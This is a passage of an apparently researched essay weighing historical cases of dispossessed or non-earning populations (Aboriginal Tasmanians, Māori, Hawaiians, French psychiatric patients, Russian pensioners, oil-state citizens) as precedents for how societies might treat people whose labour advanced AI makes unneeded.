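In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, persuaded most of the survivors to leave mainland Tasmania. About 200 of them went to the Wybalenna settlement on Flinders Island, in the strait between Tasmania and mainland Australia. The government supplied rations, clothing, huts and a doctor. By 1847 only 47 people remained, and officials moved them to a disused convict station near Hobart.

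Pneumonia, influenza and tuberculosis killed most of those who died at Wybalenna. The huts were damp and crowded, the water was bad, and the diet relied heavily on flour and salted meat. Few babies survived. Of the cases here, Wybalenna comes closest to a people living entirely on what a government chose to give them, and it supports the finding from Darfur that food alone does not keep people alive. But the settlement was very small, and its people were exiles who had just lived through a war.

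Assadi's argument for AI property rights uses Tasmania as the most plausible case of a rational total expropriation, but Assadi gets several facts about it wrong. Speaking to Filan, Assadi tentatively said the Tasmanians were exiled to Baffin Island, which is in the Canadian Arctic. Assadi also called them "basically extinct", while mentioning a small population descended from Tasmanian women and seal hunters.

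Aboriginal Tasmanians survive as a people. Families on the islands of Bass Strait maintained a distinct community, and others descend from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at Wybalenna, had 11 children and recorded songs in her own language in 1899 and 1903. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Some of them have ancestors from elsewhere in Australia, and people dispute the ancestry of others, but those disputes are about who belongs to the community, not whether it exists.

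Tasmanians had leaders, and Robinson bargained with some of them, although Assadi's essay also says the British could not negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities. In 1846 eight Tasmanians at Wybalenna petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had not been captured but had given up their country under an agreement, and had kept their side of it. Negotiation failed mainly because the colony had little reason to keep its promises to so few people.

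### Land and disease in New Zealand and Hawaii

Māori and Hawaiians lost most of their land later than they lost most of their people, which helps to separate the two causes.

There were perhaps 100,000 Māori when James Cook arrived in 1769. After new diseases and wars between tribes who had obtained muskets, there were between 70,000 and 90,000 by 1840, when many chiefs signed a treaty with Britain. A count in 1857–58 found about 56,000, and the 1896 census found 42,000. If the 1840 figure was 80,000, the population fell by 2 per cent a year until 1858 and by less than 0.8 per cent a year from then until 1896.

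Yet Māori lost most of the North Island, where the great majority of them lived, during the second period. They held about 80 per cent of it in 1860 and little more than a third by the early 1890s. The government confiscated more than 3 million acres after the wars of the 1860s, although it later returned some. It also set up a Native Land Court, which turned tribal land into titles that individuals could sell. Long hearings far from home left many owners in debt, and they sold land to repay it.

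The decline in the Māori population therefore slowed while the land loss sped up. Losing land may still have caused many deaths, because Māori were gaining resistance to new diseases and their population might have started growing decades earlier if they had kept their land. The demographer Ian Pool argues that disease drove the initial decline and that land loss then kept Māori poor and sick. The national figures fit this view but can't prove it.

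Hawaii shows the same pattern more clearly. Estimates of its population in 1778 range from about 200,000 to 800,000. Missionaries counted 130,000 people in 1832, and a census counted 71,000 Hawaiians in 1853, a fall of almost 3 per cent a year. Hawaii was an independent kingdom throughout this fall, and Hawaiians still controlled nearly all the land. Measles, whooping cough and influenza killed about 10,000 people in 1848 and 1849, and venereal disease left many women unable to have children.

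In 1848 Hawaii's king and chiefs began to divide the land into private property, and two years later foreigners gained the right to buy it. Commoners received less than 1 per cent of the land. From 1853 to 1900 the Native Hawaiian population fell by about 1.3 per cent a year, less than half as fast as before. Sugar planters complained of a shortage of workers, which should have strengthened the bargaining position of the remaining Hawaiians, but the planters brought in tens of thousands of labourers from China, Japan and Portugal.

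### The Highland Clearances

In the Scottish Highlands, landlords evicted tens of thousands of tenants between about 1750 and 1860, mostly to make room for sheep. The Countess of Sutherland's agents emptied whole valleys between 1807 and 1821 and sometimes burned the houses so that nobody could return. The tenants had farmed there for generations but had no legal title.

The population did not collapse. Sutherland had 23,100 people in 1801 and 25,800 in 1851, after the largest evictions, because estates moved many families to small plots on the coast. Its population then shrank slowly as people left for the Scottish Lowlands, Canada and Australia. The Highlanders had long lived with the diseases of the rest of Britain, so eviction did not bring new epidemics like those in Hawaii. They could also work for wages elsewhere in a fast-growing industrial economy. When potato blight struck in 1846,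 charities, landlords and the government fed enough people to keep deaths far below Ireland's.

Landlords' attitudes to emigration changed with the value of their tenants' labour. During the wars with France, estates on the west coast made large profits from kelp, a seaweed that tenants gathered and burned to make an industrial alkali. Landlords supported an 1803 law that raised the price of passage across the Atlantic, partly to keep these workers at home. After the price of kelp collapsed in the 1820s, some of the same estates paid tenants to leave, and in the 1840s and 1850s a few forced them onto ships.

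Like Irish emigrants, displaced Highlanders could go where employers wanted their labour, so their history offers little reassurance about a worldwide loss of work.

### Why the populations grew again

Native American, Māori and Hawaiian populations all began to recover within a few years of 1900. The US census counted 237,000 Native Americans in 1900 and about 357,000 in 1950, average growth of 0.8 per cent a year. The count has grown much faster since then, but much of that increase comes from people newly identifying themselves as Native American. The National Academies' *America Becoming* (2001) puts the low point of the Native population at perhaps 375,000 for the United States, Canada and Greenland together, and attributes the later growth in the United States to falling mortality and rising fertility.

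The Native American, Māori and Native Hawaiian populations began to grow again when their economic leverage was close to its lowest. Regained land did not start the recovery, since Native Americans went on losing land until 1934 and Māori land sales continued well into the twentieth century. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898, five years after a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew its queen.

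Citizenship came too late to explain the first population growth among Native Americans in the United States, since Congress did not extend it to all of them until 1924. Māori men could vote for four seats in parliament from 1867, but the Māori population kept falling for nearly 30 more years. The vote may have helped later, when Māori politicians pressed for health services and equal benefits.

Greater resistance to disease probably mattered more. As infections became common, more people caught them in childhood, when diseases such as measles are usually milder, and fewer epidemics struck whole communities at once. Congress first paid to vaccinate Native Americans against smallpox in 1832, and by the late nineteenth century enough had been vaccinated to make outbreaks less severe. In New Zealand, Māori doctors led a sanitation campaign from 1901, but the Māori population had already begun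 to grow.

Funding for Native American health care stayed very limited until 1955, so good medical services cannot explain the early recovery. Rations kept some people alive on the Plains, but many tribes received little or no food from the government. Incomes do not explain the recovery well either, because people in the former bison nations remained much poorer than other Native Americans.

High fertility let these populations grow once mortality fell. The National Academies' *Changing Numbers, Changing Needs* (1996) reports that Native American fertility was by then well above that of both white and Black Americans. Intermarriage also added to the numbers. In Hawaii, all the early growth in the Native Hawaiian population came from people with some non-Hawaiian ancestry, while the number with only Hawaiian ancestors kept falling.

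No single policy explains the differences between tribes. Shoemaker's *American Indian Population Recovery in the Twentieth Century* compares the Seneca, Cherokee, Red Lake Ojibwe, Yakama and Navajo. Hacker and Haines report that she found no clear relationship between recovery and either allotment or schooling. For example, the Cherokee and the Yakama both went through allotment, but their populations changed very differently.

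A people with little leverage can therefore grow for a century, even while it stays poor. This counts against the idea that a population must shrink once powerful people stop needing it. But dispossessed peoples could still farm, hunt or work for wages, and they gained from vaccines and sanitation that governments developed largely for the majority. An economy run by and for machines might not produce vaccines or sanitation for anyone.

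### Carvalho's comparison with AI

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, suggests in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that the devastation of Indigenous societies is possibly the closest precedent for what AI could do to human abilities in an unlikely but catastrophic future. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed rituals, hunting and political institutions. Many people could then neither continue their old way of life nor find a place in the new one.

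Carvalho argues that AI could have a similar effect without confiscating anything. A student who learns that an AI writes better code than 85 per cent of human competitors has less reason to study programming. Fewer skilled people then remain to teach others, and children grow up with fewer working adults to imitate. Employers respond by automating more, which further weakens the incentive to learn, so AI could overtake people partly because human skills are declining.

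The bison study supports part of the comparison, since it found that suddenly losing a livelihood can reduce employment and income for generations. But Feir and colleagues trace much of the persistence to a lack of credit, and people who could borrow adapted better. That suggests many could have done other work but lacked the means. The lasting poverty may therefore be due more to what governments and banks withheld than to a collapse in human abilities.

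The comparison is weaker still as a forecast of mass death. In Carvalho's worst scenario, machines serve a tiny elite after the rest of humanity has been eliminated. In the colonial cases, infections to which people had little resistance caused the largest losses, and AI has no obvious equivalent unless someone used it to make a biological weapon. Colonial governments also took children and land by force, whereas a student who gives up programming still has a home and a family.

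Carvalho argues that elites who no longer need workers would have no material reason to care about their health or welfare. The United States had little economic need for most Native Americans in 1900, but reformers still pressed it to spend money on them. Yet allotment, a policy meant to help Native Americans, took land from them and probably killed some of their children. People without leverage depend on others being willing to help and knowing how.

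### Was total expropriation rare and irrational?

Assadi draws a more hopeful lesson, arguing that conquerors seldom took everything and usually harmed themselves when they did. The British let some Indian princes keep their lands until 1948, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. Assadi argues that by removing the Cherokee, the United States lost the trust of other tribes and made later wars worse.

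Conquerors often left some property alone, but their treatment of princes and royal families is a poor guide to what happened to everyone else. Assadi told Filan that Spain kept the Aztec royals because they made the country easier to run. Central Mexico's population still fell by perhaps 80 to 90 per cent over the following century, mostly from disease. Even the partial expropriation that Assadi considers rational could be enormous. Thomas Jefferson's policy would have left Native Americans with about a tenth of their land.

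The claim that removal was irrational is also doubtful. Cotton planters and gold miners gained valuable Cherokee land, while taxpayers and soldiers elsewhere bore much of the burden. A seizure can harm a country and still profit the people who push for it. The betrayal also didn't stop other nations from dealing with the United States. Three decades later the Lakota, Cheyenne, Comanche and others signed treaties that exchanged land for payments and hunting rights, and the government broke those promises too. These nations may have distrusted the government, but they had few alternatives.

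Assadi's best reply is that humans and AIs could belong to one property system, which the Cherokee and the settlers did not. The Cherokee had moved some way towards joining one, but their private farms, written laws and Supreme Court victory did not protect them once the president and the state of Georgia wanted them gone. Assadi attributes this partly to racism, which AIs might not share, and partly to a failure to police settlers, though AIs might be better at policing.

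In one of Assadi's examples, by contrast, conquered farmers survived because their labour could produce revenue. After the Mongols conquered northern China, some of them reportedly wanted to kill the inhabitants and turn their fields into pasture. The adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded the ruler that it would be more profitable to let them keep working and tax them. People would lose this protection if machines could do all the work.

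## People without earnings in industrial societies

Industrial societies have kept most people without earnings alive, and the old, the largest such group, have lived longer and longer. But when food ran short during the two world wars, several states let tens of thousands of psychiatric patients starve, apparently without anyone ordering their deaths. These states had ration offices, railways and hospitals, so the deaths show that a functioning government can neglect people who produce little for the market.

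### Psychiatric patients in occupied France

Roughly 110,000 people lived in French psychiatric hospitals when Germany defeated France in 1940. About 45,000 patients starved to death over the next five years, according to the historian Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen in the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust* (2023). She thinks hunger probably killed more than 300,000 people across France. Psychiatric patients made up about 0.3 per cent of the population but about 15 per cent of those deaths.

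Other estimates are similar. *Mission sur le drame que les personnes handicapées mentales ou malades psychiques* (Azéma, 2015), a report to the French government, gives 78,287 deaths in French psychiatric hospitals from 1940 to 1945, at least 43,000 more than pre-war death rates would have produced. The psychiatrist Michel Caire, in *À propos de l'hécatombe par carence dans les hôpitaux psychiatriques français*, prefers about 40,000 and doubts that an exact count is possible. Lemoine gives 48,588. *The Impact of War and Occupation in Psychiatric Hospitals in France* (Legg, 2017) reports that between 3 and 10 per cent of patients died in a normal year before the occupation. At Le Vinatier, a large hospital near Lyon, 42 per cent died in 1942.

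Nutritionists at the time thought people needed an average of 2,200 calories a day. In the third quarter of 1942, the official ration in France provided 1,430 for working adults and 1,240 for old people. Psychiatric hospitals at first received the same rations as general hospitals. But most people survived by adding to their ration from gardens, the black market or relatives in the countryside, and psychiatric patients could rarely do so. They could not leave, many had lost touch with their families, and some staff stole from the hospitals' stores. The Red Cross and the main state-backed charity did not help the patients, because they did not count as war victims. As a result, psychiatric patients died at a much higher rate than other people who received the same rations.

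In March 1942 the health minister, Serge Huard, refused hospital doctors' requests for more food on the grounds that supplements were for "children and workers". Tuberculosis patients got more food if doctors thought them curable. Only 207 of France's 27,000 doctors were psychiatrists, and other specialists had a low opinion of them, but they kept asking for more food through their professional society and at a congress that October. On 4 December 1942 the government gave every psychiatric patient about 220 extra calories a day, and a quarter of them also received more meat and fat.

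At the Maison-Blanche hospital near Paris, the death rate fell from 29.4 per cent in 1942 to 18 per cent in 1943. It would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because many of the frailest patients had already died. Still, von Bueltzingsloewen reports a significant fall at most of the hospitals.

The amount of extra food was very small. About 90 grams of bread provides 220 calories, so 100,000 patients eating that much extra a day would have needed some 3,300 tonnes a year. Germany took 800,000 tonnes of bread grain from France in 1942–43, more than 200 times as much. The French government could not freely decide how much Germany took, but it could decide who went short as a result, and for more than two years it did not give these patients priority.

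It is unclear why the government changed its mind. Von Bueltzingsloewen credits the doctors' argument that a society must protect its weakest members whatever the circumstances. Azéma says no record of the reasons survives, and suggests that the minister who signed the order, Max Bonnafous, may have listened to his wife, a hospital doctor whose father was a psychiatrist. In both explanations, the patients depended on other people's access to power.

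In 1987 the psychiatrist Max Lafont argued that the French regime had used the shortage to get rid of people it considered useless, which he called "gentle extermination". Von Bueltzingsloewen searched the archives and found no such plan. Azéma read her critics and agreed with her, and the demographic study *Mortality of psychiatric inpatients in France during World War II* (2009) calls Lafont's claim proven false. In Germany, the Nazi state murdered at least 200,000 disabled people and psychiatric patients with gas, drugs and deliberate starvation, but this was a killing programme and so is not evidence about neglect.

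The French patients' deaths fit the definition of neglect, although force made them possible. An occupying army took much of the country's food, and locked doors kept the patients from looking for more.

Among the patients, women survived more often than men, and those in private asylums, in small hospitals run by nuns or in rural areas did better than those near big cities. The writer Antonin Artaud was starving in a hospital near Paris until his friends arranged a transfer to Rodez, in farming country, where the chief doctor bought food on the black market. Artaud soon regained 13 kilograms. The painter Séraphine Louis had nobody to help her, and died in a hospital north of Paris in 1942.

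About 50,000 residents of France's old people's homes died of hunger, more than in the psychiatric hospitals, but the homes housed more people, so their death rate was lower. Many residents could go out, but their weekly pocket money was too small to buy much food. They also received smaller supplements than psychiatric patients did after December 1942.

### Asylums in the First World War

Starvation and illness killed about 70,000 psychiatric patients in Germany between 1914 and 1918, according to *Central European psychiatry* (Freis, 2021). The Allies were blockading the country, and in the summer of 1917 the official ration for ordinary civilians fell to about 1,000 calories a day. As in France a generation later, patients had few ways to get extra food. There was no order to kill them. But in 1920 the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer told colleagues that they had grown used to watching patients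 die of hunger and had almost approved of it, thinking the sacrifice might keep healthy people alive.

In German-occupied Belgium, a national relief committee gave extra food to infants, pregnant women, people with tuberculosis, prisoners and children it classed as feeble-minded, but not to asylum patients. In June 1918, asylum patients received 260 grams of bread a day and the feeble-minded children received 400, according to *Excess mortality in psychiatric hospitals*, an entry in DicoPolHiS, an online dictionary of health history. The entry says relief left out the old and the insane because people did not consider them useful. That cannot be the whole explanation, since prisoners and feeble-minded children were hardly more useful to the economy.

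Majerus and Roekens (2017) report in *Deadly vulnerabilities* that the number of patients in Belgian asylums fell from 19,177 in 1914 to 15,243 in 1919. They calculate that 23 per cent of residents died overall. Belgian psychiatrists published almost nothing about the deaths afterwards. When a newspaper asked in 1919 whether officials at one large institution had stolen patients' food, its director blamed influenza and insisted that patients had never received less than 2,107 calories a day.

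Asylum deaths rose sharply even in England, which had no famine and no occupying army. Crammer's *Extraordinary deaths of asylum inpatients during the 1914-1918 war* reports that more than 20 per cent of patients in English and Welsh asylums died in 1918, compared with 10 to 11 per cent in a normal year. The army had taken over some asylums, which left the rest badly overcrowded. The official supervisory board mainly blamed cuts in food. According to *Mortality among the Insane* (1919), one doctor blamed the loss of trained male nurses, because many more men than women had died. But more men than women also died in French hospitals in the 1940s, so hunger could also explain the difference.

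Occupation did not always lead to mass death in asylums. In Norway and Denmark, which Germany occupied in 1940, death rates in psychiatric hospitals stayed about the same despite food shortages, according to the psychiatrist Mary Seeman. Both countries had more food than France, so keeping patients alive was easier there.

### Freed people after American slavery

Emancipation in the United States freed about 4 million people, most of whom had no land, savings or home of their own. Planters still wanted workers, but they often turned away people who were too old, young or sick to pick cotton. In *Sick from Freedom* (2012), the historian Jim Downs describes how smallpox, dysentery and other diseases spread through crowded refugee camps. The federal government set up about 40 hospitals for freed people but closed most of them within a few years, because officials worried about encouraging dependence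 and wanted people back on the plantations.

Historians dispute how many people died during and after emancipation in the United States. Downs estimated that at least a quarter of the 4 million freed slaves fell ill or died between 1862 and 1870. Some accounts reported this as a million deaths, but the estimate also counts people who fell ill and survived.

Census figures make a million excess deaths very unlikely. The Black population grew by 22 per cent in the 1850s, and at that rate it would have reached 5.42 million by 1870. The 1870 census counted 4.88 million, or 540,000 fewer, but that gap includes children who were never born, and the census missed many people in the South. Officials later raised the figure to 5.39 million, which almost closes the gap, but they did so partly by assuming steady growth. The figures are therefore still compatible with deaths in the tens or even hundreds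 of thousands.

The population had grown to 6.6 million by 1880, though most freed people still owned no land. They could sell their labour. The people in the greatest danger were those who could not work and had no relatives able to support them.

### Russia in the 1990s

Russian men's life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, one of the steepest peacetime falls on record in an industrial country. Women's fell by about three years. The Soviet economy had collapsed, inflation had destroyed people's savings, and many employers paid wages months late or not at all. Few people starved. Deaths rose most among men of working age, and most of the increase came from heart disease, alcohol poisoning, accidents and violence.

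David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) blamed rapid privatisation for rising death rates in post-communist countries. Comparing these countries, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise among working-age men. John Earle and Scott Gehlbach (2010) reanalysed the data and found that the association disappeared after modest changes to the analysis, such as allowing time for privatisation to affect health. Aytalina Azarova and colleagues (2017) later studied Russian industrial towns and again found higher mortality among men, by about 13 per cent, where privatisation had been fast.

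Alcohol probably explains more of the crisis. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev restricted alcohol from 1985 to 1988, and men's life expectancy rose by about three years. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) compared Russian regions and concluded that the end of this campaign accounted for a large share of the later deaths, some of which the campaign had only postponed. Stress and alcohol overlap as explanations, because men who lost their jobs or pay may have drunk more, but cheap vodka made the economic shock much deadlier than it would otherwise have been.

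Russia also provides a rare test of what happens when a state stops paying people who depend on it. In 1996 the government fell months behind on many pensions. Robert Jensen and Kaspar Richter (2004) compared pensioners who weren't paid on time with those who were. The unpaid pensioners' incomes fell by 24 per cent, and more than half were in poverty. They ate less, bought less medicine and worked more if they could, and the men were about 5 per cent more likely to die within two years. Most survived because they had gardens, relatives or some work, and because the payments resumed.

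### The handloom weavers

British handloom weavers lost most of their pay without dying out. A cotton weaver could earn more than 20 shillings a week around 1805 but only about 6 by the early 1830s. Food prices fell much less over the same period. The number of weavers kept growing until the 1820s, to more than 200,000, because the trade was easy to learn and many people had no better choice. Power looms had replaced nearly all of them by the 1850s.

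Most weavers could not vote, and Parliament rejected their requests for a minimum wage. Many families went hungry and sold their furniture. Parishes grudgingly paid relief to some who could not live on their earnings. But the population of Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, tripled from about 670,000 in 1801 to 2 million in 1851. Migrants account for part of that growth, so it doesn't prove that the weavers were healthy, but a large die-off among them would probably have been noticed.

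The weavers' children often found work in the factories that were destroying their parents' trade. Older weavers found it harder to change jobs, and some lived partly on their children's wages. With AGI, the next generation would have no growing industry to join.

### Workers who lose their jobs today

Losing a steady job can shorten a worker's life even in a rich country. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) linked Pennsylvania earnings records from the 1970s and 1980s with deaths up to 2006. They compared men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs with similar men who kept theirs. In the year after the layoff, the laid-off men's death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected, and 20 years later it was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. If the increase lasted for the rest of his life, a man laid off at 40 would live 1 to 1.5 years less. The effect was larger for men whose earnings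 fell more.

The increase is small in absolute terms. If 3 in 1,000 men of a certain age normally die in a year, doubling the death rate raises that to 6.

Generous benefits may not prevent the harm of losing a job. In Sweden, Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie (2009) found that mortality rose by 44 per cent among men in the first four years after they lost their jobs in workplace closures, while women's overall mortality did not rise. Deaths from suicide and alcohol roughly doubled for both sexes.

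Effects on whole communities are harder to measure. In 2000 the US Congress removed the threat of sudden tariff increases on Chinese goods, which exposed some counties' industries to much more competition than others. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2020) found that a county at the 75th percentile of exposure had about 2 to 3 more fatal drug overdoses a year per 100,000 people than one at the 25th. The national rate in 2000 was about 6. But the opioid epidemic was spreading at the same time, and Christopher Ruhm (2019) attributed less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths to local economic decline.

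A weak economy can even reduce deaths overall. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that during the recession of 2007–09, each extra percentage point of local unemployment lowered the death rate by about 0.5 per cent, partly because the air became cleaner. None of these studies suggests that job losses could make a population die out through higher mortality alone. Job losses may also affect how many children people have, however.

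### Pensioners and disabled people

Hundreds of millions of people in rich countries have retired, and they are living longer than ever. An American aged 65 could expect to live another 14 years in 1950 and about 19.5 in 2023. The poverty rate among older Americans has fallen from 35 per cent in 1959 to around 10 per cent. Rich countries spend roughly 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, and more on health care, for people whose labour employers mostly no longer need.

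Better medicine explains much of this gain, but old people benefited because somebody paid for it. Americans qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, at 65. David Card, Carlos Dobkin and Nicole Maestas (2009) compared seriously ill patients admitted to American hospitals just before and just after that age. Those just over 65 were 20 per cent less likely to die within a week.

Many pensioners still have leverage, because they own homes and savings and vote in large numbers. People with severe disabilities from birth are a stronger counterexample, because many have never earned or owned much. The median age at death of Americans with Down syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability, rose from 25 in 1983 to 49 in 1997. Surgeons had become more willing to repair their heart defects, and more of them lived with their families rather than in institutions.

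This protection can weaken when care is scarce. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, Alabama still had an emergency plan with instructions for hospitals not to offer ventilators to some people with severe intellectual disabilities. Disability groups complained, and the state withdrew the plan after the federal government intervened.

### Why some groups survived

Researchers and campaigners have offered several reasons why societies support people who cannot earn. The table compares five groups, and its entries are simplifications.

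| Group | Could vote | Had outsiders able to help | Had worked in the past | Others expected to join them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients, France, 1940–42 | No | Rarely | Many | Rarely | Mass starvation |
| Residents of old people's homes, France, 1940–45 | No | Rarely | Most | Yes | Many starved |
| Freed people unable to work, 1860s | Few, and only later | Often, but poor | Many, unpaid | Rarely | Heavy, uncounted losses |
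| Pensioners in rich democracies | Yes | Usually | Most | Yes | Living longer |
| People severely disabled from birth, rich democracies | Some | Usually | Few | Rarely | Living longer |

Past work and everyone's expectation of growing old may help people agree to pay for pensions in prosperous times, but these motives quickly failed to protect the residents of French old people's homes when food ran short. Past work also does not seem necessary for support, since people disabled from birth have lived longer without it.

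The effect of having the vote is harder to judge, because nobody in occupied France or Belgium could remove the government. England had a working parliament and a free press, yet its asylum death rate still doubled. This suggests that democracy protects large or visible groups better than small ones in institutions. It is consistent with Sen's claim that functioning democracies avoid famines, since the deaths were too few and too hidden to threaten any government. Weavers survived without the vote, but they had relief, family and other work.

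Family and friends made a clear difference in wartime. According to Lemoine, French prisons had similar rations to the psychiatric hospitals but fewer deaths from hunger, partly because prisoners could trade on the black market. Political prisoners also received outside help that patients did not. Artaud recovered because friends found a doctor who could get food. Outsiders could help only because they had some food, money or influence of their own.

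Moral concern sometimes changed policy, but slowly and only through people officials would listen to. French psychiatric patients eventually received more food than old people, even though far more voters and officials could expect to grow old than to become psychiatric patients. The most likely reason is that hospital psychiatrists campaigned for their patients, while old people's homes had no comparable group of doctors.

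Expected usefulness mattered too. French officials gave priority to workers, the young and tuberculosis patients who might recover. During the First World War, French doctors gave priority to mentally ill soldiers who might return to the front. At the Le Mans asylum, a quarter of these soldiers died, compared with 40 per cent of all patients, according to DicoPolHiS. The soldiers were probably younger and healthier to begin with, which would explain some of the difference.

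When food was scarce, people without earnings were safest if officials expected them to be useful, if they could look for food themselves, or if someone outside could provide food or argue for them. Those most likely to starve had none of these protections. In prosperous times, the same societies usually fed everyone because it required little sacrifice.

The sacrifice might also be small in an automated economy, but in all these cases the relatives, doctors and taxpayers who helped were mostly people whose work the economy needed. If almost everyone lost their earnings at once, far fewer people would have a relative with money to spare or a doctor whose protests officials had reason to listen to.

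## How states treat citizens when they live on oil

Some governments get so much money from oil that they already have little need for their citizens' work or taxes. Kuwait's government gets most of its revenue from oil, charges citizens no income tax and employs most working citizens. Some oil states treat their citizens badly, but others have given them free health care and long lives while allowing them few political rights. Such care would be surprising if rulers looked after people only because they needed their labour or money.

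### Rentier-state theory

Economic rent is income above the cost of production. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. The economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, used "rentier state" for a government that receives large rents from abroad. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, helped turn this into a general theory. In his definition, the rents go directly to the state, and only a few people produce them while everyone else distributes or spends them. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the subject with Beblawi, contrasted states that live off their own economies with "allocation states", whose main job is to hand out money from abroad.

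*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) draws on earlier studies of particular countries to identify the theory's three main reasons why rents free rulers from their people.

Rulers who don't need taxes don't have to bargain with their citizens for them. Kings in early modern England and France had to consult representatives to raise money. In Kuwait and Qatar, rulers became less accountable to the merchant families after the discovery of oil. Scholars summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing the slogan of the American Revolution.

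Oil money also lets rulers buy consent with jobs, subsidies and favours, as the Saudi and Libyan governments did, and it pays for repression. In the 1990s the government of the Republic of Congo used an oil boom to build up its army and train a special presidential guard.

Each mechanism has exceptions. The political scientist John Waterbury objected that heavy taxes in the Middle East had often caused revolts but rarely demands for democracy. The Shah of Iran had plenty of money for favours and soldiers, yet a revolution overthrew him in 1979.

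The theory also doesn't clearly predict citizens' welfare. Two rulers could be equally independent of taxpayers, yet one might buy consent by building hospitals for everyone while the other relies on repression and builds none. The theory therefore explains why citizens lose influence better than it explains whether they survive.

### The intelligence curse

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory to AI. They argue that "powerful actors" (states, companies and other large organisations) care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money through taxes and profits, and they can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening to rebel. AGI would remove the first reason, and the powerful would no longer have an incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

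Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners first, then lay off more senior staff layer by layer as AI improves, until some firms have no human employees. Governments would come to depend on taxing AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Schools, roads and benefits would no longer pay for themselves by producing taxable workers. Parents might still prefer a human teacher, but nobody with power would gain by funding the school. They write that people would live on charity at best, and at worst would be unable to earn even a subsistence wage, with nobody stepping in to help.

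They think this curse would be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run the army and the bureaucracy, but AI could replace those people too. A ruler with good surveillance and cheap armed drones would have little to fear from an uprising. Competition also discourages governments from taxing AI companies to support everyone, because a country that did so might fall behind one that did not.

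Drago and Laine do not think this is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, and they want stronger democratic institutions. They acknowledge that Norway has shared its oil wealth well.

A government can draw a large share of its revenue from one industry and still answer to voters, as Norway's does. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent in the average rich country in 2022. Drago and Laine say that one sign of the curse taking hold would be AI providing as large a share of revenue as oil does in these two countries. Because Norway is an exception, a better sign would be falling spending on people as that share rises.

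### Does oil prevent democracy?

Ross tested the political part of the theory on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with its exports five years earlier. The analysis also took account of income, the Muslim share of the population, past democracy and whether the state belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The most relevant parts of the result are

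democracy score = … − 0.035 × oil − 0.046 × minerals + 0.92 × ln(income) + …

Oil (including gas and coal) and minerals are measured here by their exports as a percentage of the economy. Kuwait's fuel exports were worth about 46 per cent of its economy in the mid-1990s, which implies a democracy score about 1.6 points lower than it would have had without them. Doubling a country's income was associated with a rise of only about 0.64 points, so oil exports on Kuwait's scale offset the democratic benefit of about two and a half doublings of income.

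These numbers come mostly from comparing different countries, and oil states may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to oil. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect was no longer statistically significant with fixed effects, a method that removes every lasting difference between countries and tests only whether each country changes when its oil income does.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over time, using records going back as far as 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, democracy declined as resource income rose in only eight. The two rose together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

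Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that both sides were partly right. Oil had little effect on whether countries became democratic before the 1970s, but from about 1980 it strongly hindered them. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth per person a year. Countries producing less than $500 worth were five times as likely to become democratic as those producing $500 or more.

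They also criticised Haber and Menaldo for comparing each oil state only with its own past. Suppose oil states gain 10 points of democracy over 30 years while similar states without oil gain 30 points. The oil states have improved, but oil may still have held them back by 20 points. Actual oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but by much less than other countries.

Andersen and Ross attribute the timing to a change in who received the oil profits. Until the 1960s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. The dates fit this explanation, but Andersen and Ross say they can't prove it without better data on nationalisation.

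Their estimates also depend heavily on the year in which oil's effect is assumed to start. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect starts in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it starts in 1984. Even on generous assumptions, oil explains only about 4.5 per cent of the variation in democracy within the authoritarian oil states.

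Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that oil's political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic, and Mexico and Indonesia both ended long-standing authoritarian rule while producing a lot of oil. Smith and Waldner also see signs that oil helped some new democracies last. Their argument weakens the case for a general law that governments stop answering to people whose taxes they don't need.

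If Andersen and Ross are right about nationalisation, a government might escape its citizens' influence only once it collects the income from AI for itself. As long as private companies keep most of the profit, the danger would come more from their owners. Taxing them heavily could fund support for everyone, but it would also make the state less dependent on the rest of the population.

### Oil and child survival

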